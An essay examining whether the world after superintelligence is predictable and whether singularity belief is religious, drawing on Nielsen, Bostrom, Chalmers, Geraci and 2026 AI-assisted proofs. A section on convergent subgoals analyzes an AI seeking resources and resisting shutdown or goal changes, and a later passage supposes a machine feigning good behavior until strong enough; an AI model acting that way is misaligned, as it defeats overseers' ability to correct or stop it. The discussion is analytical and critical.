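Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that to predict something is to give different probabilities to different possible futures. Nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the information available beforehand justified a very high probability that he would. So anyone who calls the world after superintelligence wholly unpredictable has to say that no possible future is more likely than any other.

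That position is hard to state consistently. Suppose someone who claims to know nothing about the later world gives equal odds to each possible answer when asked whether today's cities will still exist. If the answers are "yes" and "no", the cities have a 50% chance. If they are "standing and inhabited", "standing and empty" and "gone", the chance is 67%. The result depends on how the person divides up the futures, so equal odds can't represent complete ignorance. A believer could avoid the problem by refusing to give any odds, but Nielsen had examples that count against this too.

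Nielsen thought it very likely that even a superintelligence could not send signals faster than light, because such signals could carry messages into the past and no evidence suggests that this is possible. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them. For some observers, a faster-than-light signal would arrive before it was sent, so a person with a moving partner could receive the answer to a question before asking it. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so if this limit holds, nothing a superintelligence did on Earth could affect that star for at least four years.

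The next example came from quantum mechanics in 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine correctly copies two states, 0 and 1, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. A quantum system can also be in a combination of the two, a·0 + b·1. Because the equations of quantum mechanics are linear, the machine must treat each part of the combination as it would treat that part alone, so it produces a·00 + b·11. But two copies of the combination would be (a·0 + b·1)(a·0 + b·1), which multiplies out to a²·00 + ab·01 + ab·10 + b²·11. The results match only if a or b is zero, so the machine cannot copy a state that combines 0 and 1.

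The researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so someone could have found the limit half a century earlier. Nielsen inferred that people could discover more limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

Nielsen's example from computer science was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding an electronic circuit's output from a short description of the circuit. The description can be far smaller than the circuit, just as the phrase "a million ones" is shorter than a million ones written out. A few pages could describe a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates, and a computer evaluating a billion billion gates a second would need about 40,000 years to finish. Shortcuts exist for some circuits, but mathematicians have proved that no ordinary program solves every case efficiently. He said the proof also covered quantum computers. That was a reasonable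 belief, but in 1998 nobody had proved it, even for ordinary computers that can make random choices.

These exclusions are real predictions, but they leave an enormous number of futures open, just as the rules of chess allow an enormous number of games. A superintelligence might also be able to change everything people care about without solving the hardest cases of a problem or sending signals faster than light. Nielsen acknowledged that he was not sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even today.

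### What Vinge kept

Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively. He later conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not attainable.

More generally, he fell back on his milder claim that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable". He added only that people could plausibly create such intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years.

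Hanson found the milder wording hard to object to and turned to the speed of change. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that the world of our descendants a billion years from now is hard to imagine. He found Vinge's view radical because it suggested that a comparable change might take only a few years. Hanson and Max More both doubted this, and Vinge replied with little more than his comparison between thought and natural selection. Hanson gave up on September 16, near the end of the discussion, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic opinions about timing.

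Hanson's complaint about speed was fair, but his suggestion that nothing specific was left to discuss was less so, because Vinge had offered a rival scenario and a way to tell which one was coming true. In the rival scenario, progress stalls because the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Making a computer a million times more powerful would then bring only twice the gain of making it a thousand times more powerful. Vinge said he would bet on this scenario if programmers kept designing systems by deterministic engineering. If the builders of very large systems turned to unpredictable, biological methods instead, he would expect the singularity. He guessed that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal or biological terms.

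That turned out to be a good guess, though perhaps a few years early. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, written in October 2026, describes language models as grown like a plant rather than constructed like a bridge, and adds that people know these models work but not how. So Vinge's milder claim already fits the technology in one respect, even though he made it about a world with superhuman minds. This also shows that he could foresee something about a technology whose makers would not understand how it works.

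### Goals that most agents would share

Bostrom's track hypothesis requires some knowledge of what a superintelligence values. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro later argued, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), that part of its behavior can be predicted without that knowledge. Bostrom developed this argument in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012).

A machine whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible and one whose goal is to protect a forest will both do better with more electricity, equipment and money. Both will usually fail if somebody switches them off or replaces their goal. If they are intelligent enough to recognize this, they have a reason to gather resources, keep running and resist changes to their goals, even though nobody asked them to. Intermediate aims like these, which serve a wide range of final aims, are called convergent subgoals.

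A simple example shows how strongly a machine could favor staying on. Suppose it can either let its operators switch it off, or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes, and that its preferences among the ten outcomes are random. Each outcome is then equally likely to be its favorite, so it does best by staying on in nine cases out of ten. With 99 other outcomes, it does best by staying on in 99 cases out of 100. This is because staying on keeps more outcomes available, even if it isn't pleasant or valuable in itself.

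If the argument works, an observer who doesn't know what a superintelligence wants could still expect it to seek resources. That would partly fill the gap that the chess argument leaves when the goal is unknown. There would be exceptions, just as a chess player who wanted to lose would willingly give away the queen.

The main objection is that the argument assumes an agent that cares about how the world turns out, plans far ahead and takes its own survival into account. Machines can be highly capable without these traits. Deep Blue played to win and beat the world champion, but it never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it dealt only with positions on a chessboard. Any machine can be described as pursuing some goal, but so can a rock that stays where it is, so the description alone doesn't predict whether something will seek resources such as electricity. The calculation has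 a related weakness, because nobody chooses a machine's goals at random. Developers might deliberately give a machine a small task with a deadline, for which extra resources are no use.

Nielsen made a simpler version of this objection in 1998. He wrote that very intelligent beings may have neither the inclination nor the ability to control everything, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for President. He also pointed out that both humans and bacteria have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, since they mostly don't compete for the same things. But a superintelligence might want some of the same land and energy as people, and unlike Feynman, it could copy itself.

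Defenders reply that people have good commercial reasons to build machines that plan over long periods and pursue goals on their own. So the prediction is best stated with its conditions: a superintelligence can be expected to seek resources and resist shutdown if it has lasting goals in the outside world and those goals don't limit what it may use. Even with these conditions, the prediction goes well beyond what the unpredictability thesis allows.

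In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrated the danger with an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computers to get as much computing power as possible. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recalled this story in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude.

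The solar system's survival is weak evidence against convergent subgoals, because Claude worked on the problem with a mathematician and had no way to take planets apart. The proof shows that a machine can solve this problem without being the sort of agent in Bostrom's story. Yudkowsky still considered the result alarming, and compared it to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI also raised the opposite possibility, that the ability needed for such proofs does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. AI's abilities would then be very uneven, which is what we would expect if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions.

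### Two proofs from November 2026

The Riemann proof is also relevant to the dispute about comprehension. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved. He released about 17 million lines of code, which would fill about 340,000 pages at 50 lines a page. The code is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

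Nobody had to read them to find out whether the proof was correct. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small program called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that the argument has no gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The day after Alpöge's announcement, the organization that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof.

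A weak chess player watching Kasparov can't predict his moves, but can check that each one is legal and recognize checkmate. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so people can check some of the work of minds that outperform them.

People can check a proof without understanding it, and mathematicians relied on this before AI could find such proofs. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* describes how the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked experts in computer checking to verify one of his proofs in 2020, because nobody else knew the subject well enough to vouch for it. After half a year, they confirmed it was correct.

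Much of the difficulty with the Riemann proof was probably its length. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. That is still about 1,500 pages, and turning it into ordinary mathematics may take a while. But this looks more like the situation Hanson and Sullivan described, in which people need time and help to understand, than like one in which they are incapable of understanding.

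The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, announced earlier that month, is better evidence for Hanson. The conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, completed the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he added that leading researchers who had seen it in advance had explained the result. Four researchers at Stanford had proved a special case only that August, so at least some people were well prepared to follow the general proof.

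The result is also the kind of limit Nielsen hoped people would find. When the input is random data with no hidden pattern, a quantum computer's advantage is never exponential. If this limit applies to all quantum computers, it also applies to any that a superintelligence might build. An AI has therefore helped people predict a limit on what later AIs can do.

These examples show that a machine can go beyond its human guide and still produce work that people can verify and, in at least one case, understand. They don't show whether people could understand a superintelligence, because neither system far surpasses people in practically every intellectual activity.

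### Checking a result and predicting a mind

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to trust because its correctness depends only on what is on the page, not on who wrote it or why. A superintelligence's plan for a national economy couldn't be verified by a proof-checking kernel. Even in physics, as the head of Physical Superintelligence acknowledged, people have to confirm computed results by experiment. If the economic plan could do serious harm, people might want to avoid testing it that way.

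Lean also can't check whether a proof answers the right question. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) notes that a human reader has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture that Aaronson and Ambainis published. A specialist can do this because mathematicians agree on what the terms mean, but nobody has a comparable definition of a good future. This makes the first step of Bostrom's track hypothesis difficult, since a machine could satisfy a written goal perfectly without doing what its makers meant.

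Checking a machine's past work also doesn't show what it will do next. Mathematicians knew what Claude was trying to prove because Alpöge had chosen the problem, but they would have known much less about a system that chose its own problems. To predict what such a system would do, people would need to learn its goals by watching it in many situations or examining its internal workings.

Researchers have made uneven progress at understanding what happens inside AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers learned in 2023 to match concepts with combinations of artificial neurons in a small model. The methods later worked poorly on real language models, and different teams mapping the same model got different results. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that the outlook was much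 better and that people could now understand most neurons even in very large models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called this an important advance but did not think it meant researchers would soon be able to explain these models.

Many of the field's most senior researchers had voiced doubts before. According to Hyperdimensional, Chris Olah of Anthropic thought a large part of the activity in neural networks might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", and Cammarata had once become pessimistic about the subject. The maps had also been of little practical use. For example, researchers who tried to detect lies with them generally did no better than with simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten.

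We might be able to predict what a model will do without a complete account of how it works. People ran steam engines long before they had a science of thermodynamics, and could tell well enough that an engine would pump water. Even a complete account might not be sufficient, since Deep Blue's programmers had one and still couldn't predict its moves. They knew its goal because they had written it into the program. But the makers of a language model train it toward the behavior they want, and then have to find out what goals, if any, it has acquired.

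## Is belief in the singularity a religious belief in secular form?

Many people feel sure that superintelligent machines will bring endless life, or that they will end humanity, even though nobody can yet read a machine's goals reliably. Some critics trace this confidence to religion. They see belief in the singularity as a new kind of eschatology (religious teaching about the end of the present world and what comes after it), with computers in the place of God.

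Critics who compare belief in the singularity to religion may mean that the belief has religious ancestors or satisfies religious wishes, that believers rely on faith because they lack evidence, or that believers pick dates for the singularity that would save them from dying. Each accusation can be true without the others. Someone could have excellent reasons for a belief with religious ancestors, or have no religious leanings and still pick a date out of wishful thinking.

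### What the ancient texts and the robot books share

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a new heavenly one, and expect to receive purified bodies so they can live there.

He drew on texts such as the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and 4 Ezra. Their writers believed that God would soon defeat the evil forces that make good people suffer. They thought sin had tainted human beings, who would need glorified, angelic bodies to enter a pure kingdom. They also thought all of this was certain to happen because God had planned it in advance.

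Geraci found the same pattern in a group of popular science books. The main ones are by Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked for many years at Carnegie Mellon University. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, matched particular passages to each mark:

- **Alienation.** In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. He and Kurzweil both complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and that creatures made of protein will never think as well as machines. The body is the trouble here, as sin was for Paul.
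- **A new world.** People will move their minds into machines and eventually live in cyberspace. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". In *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected robots to spread across the universe and leave behind "a subtler world" with less action and more thought. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the "dumb" matter of the universe would become intelligent.
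- **Transformed bodies.** An uploaded mind can make copies of itself, so it need never die. Even the dead may return, because machines with enough computing power could simulate them. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern and not a particular body, which would make the replica as good as the original. (Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers for this purpose.)

In singularity belief, evolution takes the place of God's plan. Moravec and Kurzweil present the outcome as inevitable, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis suggested that the laws of physics might themselves lead to supremely intelligent machines.

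The parallels are close for these two men but weaker for others on Geraci's list. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and the chess player and AI writer David Levy doesn't say clearly whether anyone will upload. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't require uploading or a paradise, so a person could accept his whole argument and still expect to die at a normal age.

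Geraci and Robinson later put dualism first in the definition, meaning a sharp division between mind and body, or software and hardware. This is more open to dispute, because much Christian teaching holds that a soul can exist without a body, while software always needs hardware. Most people who hope to upload their minds also consider themselves materialists.

If religious background shapes what people hope for from machines, those hopes should differ between religious traditions. Geraci looked at Japan, where Shinto allows for spiritual power in manmade objects as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. In 1928 some visitors prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built for the celebration of Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though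 he doubted that anyone could be sure of a robot ever becoming conscious. In these examples robots become part of a world that is already sacred, so people don't need to escape to a new one. The examples fit Geraci's theory, but he chose them himself, covered only one country outside the West, and said that scholars needed considerably more data.

He wanted people to notice the religious content of Moravec's and Kurzweil's books because the books influenced research funding and public policy. He thought this mattered whether or not their predictions were accurate, and he did not argue that the predictions were wrong.

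### Jesuits, nerds and the Rapture

Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up as an evangelical Christian and studied at a Bible college before she lost her faith. In *God in the Machine* (2017), she describes how she was then drawn to transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and lifespan. She traces the idea back to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist. In the 1940s, Teilhard imagined that machines would help join human minds in a worldwide network, and that consciousness would converge on an "Omega Point", where it would unite with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist and an atheist, popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s for a secular version of the idea.

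The best-known version of the comparison is a joke. Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, when God will lift the faithful bodily into heaven. Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and Shalizi (1999) picked out the line in his review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. Stross and Cory Doctorow later called a novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, and Doctorow said they had "nicked" the title from MacLeod. People who use the phrase against believers don't usually mention that the singularity does happen in MacLeod's novel.

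Believers in the singularity also joked that it resembled the rapture. The business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, spoke of "the technorapture" and expected life to become very strange by the 2030s.

Several sympathizers seriously compared the singularity to religion in Hanson's 1998 debate. David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of being through knowledge and skill. He included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s and the plans for space colonies of the 1970s. He thought such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which can be unkind to clever people. The writer Damien Broderick, who had published a book about the singularity, asked whether it might be no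 better than a cargo cult, and regretted that its expected date was so close to those proposed by the superstitious. Max More found in it "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes".

Sandberg was the most worried of them. He thought the idea suited human minds too well, and that the version in which people turn into something unknowable was the most dangerous because people could easily take it for destiny and feel helpless. In making this point, he compared "we cannot predict anything" to "it is the will of God". Both statements end the discussion without giving anyone a way to find out whether they are true.

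Whether all this counts as a religion depends on how religion is defined. Geraci borrowed the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition clearly covers transhumanists, but it also covers anyone who argues about the rights of apes. Geraci also applied Chidester's phrase "authentic fakes" to transhumanism. Chidester used it for fraudulent practices that still serve a real religious function by giving people meaning and a community.

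The anthropologist Beth Singler is warier of such labels. She studies how people talk about AI in religious terms, including social media users who call themselves "blessed by the algorithm" when a platform promotes their posts. In *Will AI Create A Religion?*, Singler (2024) took up a question that members of the public often ask. When someone at a British Christian festival asked her whether AI would lead to fake religions, she asked what assumptions lay behind the word "fake". Her approach suits a study of what believers do and say, but such a study need not establish whether their beliefs are true.

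### Why ancestry is a poor test

In 2011 Stross traced the idea of the singularity to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who taught that people had a duty to use science to resurrect their ancestors. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader found the history interesting but dismissed the argument as guilt by association.

Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not evidence for or against the ring, and chemists settled the matter in other ways.

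The argument from ancestry also applies too broadly. ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an extract from a later book by Geraci, traces the salvation promised by science and technology in general to Christian theology. If that is right, ancestry gives us no more reason to doubt mind uploading than to doubt vaccines.

In 1998, More wrote that the singularity needed critical examination because people found it so attractive. An attractive belief can spread further than the evidence justifies, so the number of people who hold it is weaker evidence than usual that it is true.

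A made-up example shows how much weaker someone's belief is as evidence when the claim is pleasant to believe. Suppose a person thinks two claims, one dull and one thrilling, are each as likely to be true as false. She then learns that a well-read friend believes both. The chance that he would believe the dull claim is 30% if it is true and 5% if it is false. For the thrilling claim, the chance is 60% if it is true and still 50% if it is false, because it is so pleasant to believe. His opinion should raise her confidence in the dull claim to 86% (30/35), but in the thrilling one only to 55% (60/110).

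The appeal of a belief is a reason to give less weight to other people's enthusiasm for it, but not to think it false, since their enthusiasm still makes even a thrilling claim slightly more likely. Nor does the appeal affect an argument that readers can check for themselves.

Geraci's evidence suggests that enthusiasm for the singularity ran ahead of expert opinion. In his survey of robotics hobbyists, 30% had read at least one of the books he called apocalyptic. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places in its first graduate program. In a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, most contributors thought that a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. That estimate now looks much too long, so in this case trusting the experts over the enthusiasts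 would have left people further from the truth.

Disbelief can be comforting too, since someone with a career, a pension and small children has reasons to hope that the world of 2050 will be recognizable. Brin openly based his belief on a wish. He argued that as weapons of mass destruction spread, humanity would need to become wiser quickly to survive, so he considered a singularity very likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". That is a good reason to want a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

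Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires' plans for superintelligence and space settlement amount to an ideology of salvation that is also good for business. It promises an escape from death and every other limit. Religion News Service quotes an article in which he wrote that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. This may fairly describe some effects of their warnings, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. But a warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. Becker's point is a good reason to discount what companies say about their own products, though it has less force against a critic with nothing to sell.

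### Faith, proof and Chalmers's premises

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his co-author Alexander Bringsjord made a different accusation, which doesn't depend on history. They considered claims that are "weighty" and "unseen", meaning that they concern something of great importance that nobody has observed. Two examples are the claim that God exists and the claim that the singularity will happen within about a century.

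They allowed three views about when a person should believe such a claim. Rationalists require a deductive proof in the strong form of the view, and at least one deductive argument with an evident conclusion in the moderate form. Empiricists require direct perception of the thing or event. Fideists think people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it.

The Bringsjords then argued by elimination that belief in the singularity was fideism, meaning that it rested on faith rather than reason. They rejected the abstract arguments for the singularity and held that direct observation counted against it, because in 2011 a sharp toddler could use language far better than any machine. They added that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking, and that it had no place in science or engineering.

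The full version, which they published in 2012 with Paul Bello, concluded that people who believe in the singularity are fideists whether or not it happens. It did not rule out that the singularity will happen.

Their three categories leave out the way people usually reason about the future. Nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened, so no forecast can satisfy their empiricist, and few forecasts are proofs. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will probably develop lung disease can neither prove it nor observe it yet, but she is reasoning from evidence to a probability, not relying on faith. Vinge gave much the same reply in 2012, saying that pure rationalism was little use outside mathematics. He thought planners should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one was coming true. He also accepted that some of the people involved might be acting partly on faith, and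 didn't mind, because without them there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong reader pointed out a simpler mistake by the Bringsjords. They set out to debunk arguments for the singularity, so believers must have offered some. Believing something because of a bad argument is a mistake, but it is not fideism, which is belief based on faith rather than argument.

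The argument that the 2012 paper mainly attacked came from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of his argument assumes that no "defeater" gets in the way:

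1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivially true.

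The conclusion follows from the premises, so a skeptic has to reject at least one of them. Chalmers supported the first with an argument from brain emulation, which holds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as a person. The 2012 paper replied that human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer, perhaps resembling an idealized machine that can complete infinitely many steps. In that case ordinary computers could never match them, so the premise isn't certain.

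That is true but does little to weaken the argument. Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity, answered that there was no evidence that brains had such powers. Chalmers had already pointed out that the argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. If brains depend on some unusual physical process, engineers might be able to build machines that use it too. He also gave human-level AI before 2100 only a somewhat better than even chance, and said that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

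The other premises seem easier to doubt. An emulated brain is only as clever as the person it copies, so it doesn't by itself lead to AI+. Chalmers thought the next step was natural because computer technology always advances. In 1998, Max More had objected that the world already had plenty of humans with human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not yet produced anything higher.

Writing out the premises also shows how quickly doubt compounds. Someone who gives the first premise an 80% chance, and each of the others 80% if the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 60% each, the result is about 22%. Someone who reaches 51% this way may have chosen bad numbers but has not made a leap of faith. The charge of religious belief applies much better to people who call the singularity inevitable, because an argument with uncertain premises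 cannot make its conclusion certain.

The toddler comparison is out of date, because machines now converse fluently in dozens of languages. Anyone who counted their inability to talk as evidence against the singularity in 2011 should now count their fluency as at least slight evidence for it. But this was always weak evidence, because the dispute was about what machines would do over the following century.

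### Do people expect the singularity just before they die?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues expected to upload their minds into computers. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", which the roboticist Rodney Brooks later described. Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and each person's predicted date matched the year he would turn seventy.

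Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, retold this story and drew from it a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that most favorable predictions about future technology give a date within the predictor's lifetime. Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly gathered predictions of the singularity himself. In about half of them, the predictor expected it before his own death, assuming that he lived to be 100. This assumption is generous, since Kurzweil's date of 2045, when he would be 97, counts as within his lifetime but would not if he died at 90.

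Kelly's law is also weaker than what Maes reported. A 30-year-old woman who expects human-level AI in ten years fits the law, but she isn't counting on it to save her just before she would otherwise die.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the last-minute version using a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. Ninety-five gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range the predictor gave, or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance.

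Of the 55 predictions for which the predictor's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12, or 22%, gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is about what chance would produce, since a ten-year window would include 20% of the dates if they were spread evenly over the fifty years around the expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used another method on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so the correlation between age and waiting time would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

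These results count heavily against the idea that fear of death determines when people predict human-level AI will arrive. They don't show that Maes was wrong about her colleagues. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI would not in itself save anybody's life, but uploading might, so people may be more wishful about uploading. Nobody can tell whether Maes was right without her data.

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar spread of waiting times. One explanation is that researchers who predict AI in about twenty years make their work seem important now, and won't be embarrassed until late in their careers if they are wrong. This pattern could also produce Kelly's result without any fear of death.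 If everyone said "twenty years", nearly everyone under 60 would be predicting AI within their own lifetime.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' predictions were no better than anyone else's. The predicted dates did vary widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake, and both researchers agreed. They had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec, Brooks and Good each appeared in both groups, so the study had partly compared people with themselves.

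Armstrong also sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them. In the table, AGI researchers are people who work specifically on machines with general, human-like ability.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

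He warned that the data were extremely sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers and futurists were much more optimistic than the rest, perhaps because of wishful thinking or because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose it as a career. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. The tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years remained after the correction in every group except "everyone else".

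Predictions of when AI will arrive can be wrong for reasons other than wishful thinking. Armstrong and Sotala noted that experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and people who predict the arrival of AI get no such practice. They also distinguished "grind", which needs only more work and money and whose duration a project manager can estimate fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for so long that they thought a proof was probably not close. Alpöge and Claude produced their computer-checked proof fourteen years later, in November 2026.

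### How forecasts of superintelligence differ from prophecy

Good and Solomonoff described a mechanism that anyone can check for weak steps, such as Solomonoff's assumption that each doubling of speed needs the same amount of thought. The Book of Revelation describes no such mechanism, because God can bring about the events it predicts without one. Kurzweil's case is less clear. He explains why one technology replaces another, but when he extends the resulting curve to the awakening of the universe, he relies on it much as an apocalyptic writer relied on a divine plan.

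Singularity believers also don't expect a supernatural being to act for them. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, Singularity Utopia (2011) called the singularity the opposite of religion because it rests on confidence in human abilities and not on miracles. Moravec seems to have felt the same. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls an email in which Moravec, then working at a company that built warehouse robots, said he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it. This is a real difference from religion, but singularity believers can still be wrong. Brin's list includes Marxists, who didn't rely on God either.

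Forecasts of the singularity can fail, and some dated ones already have, but that alone doesn't distinguish them from religious forecasts, which also fail. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) discussed Kurzweil alongside Hal Lindsey, an American evangelist who suggested in 1970 that the biblical end times would come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Skeptics sometimes point out that no prophecy of a new world has yet come true, but this settles the question only if the singularity is that kind of prophecy. How people respond to a doubtful date is more revealing. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky predicted that the singularity would come by 2021. Long before then, he marked the article obsolete and gave up its argument, which extrapolated from computer hardware.

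In this respect, the unpredictability thesis is more like a religious doctrine than any dated forecast is. After the singularity, nothing could count against the claim that its results were unforeseeable, because a believer could call any correct forecast a lucky guess. Sandberg's complaint about the will of God applies to this thesis but hardly at all to Chalmers's three premises.

Many people who expect superintelligence also expect it to kill them. Vinge listed human extinction as a possible result in 1993, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In apocalyptic texts the righteous come through the destruction and receive their reward, but in Yudkowsky's forecast nobody does. A wish to live forever would be an odd explanation for this belief, though people may get other satisfactions from it, such as the feeling that they live at the most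 important moment in history.

A forecast of disaster can still be hard to refute with evidence. If a machine behaves well for years, a pessimist may say it is only pretending until it is strong enough to stop. Some philosophers have compared this to the reply that God permits evil for reasons people cannot see. The pessimist may be right, because a clever machine with bad goals would have a motive to behave well at first. But a pessimist who reasons this way should be able to name a test that would change their mind, such as a reliable examination of the machine's internal workings.

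### What working systems change

When Geraci was writing, believers mostly had charts of computing speed to show doubters. They can now point to machines that prove theorems, write software and hold conversations. A person who expects machines to surpass people at most intellectual work may be wrong about when or whether this will happen, but there is some evidence for the expectation.

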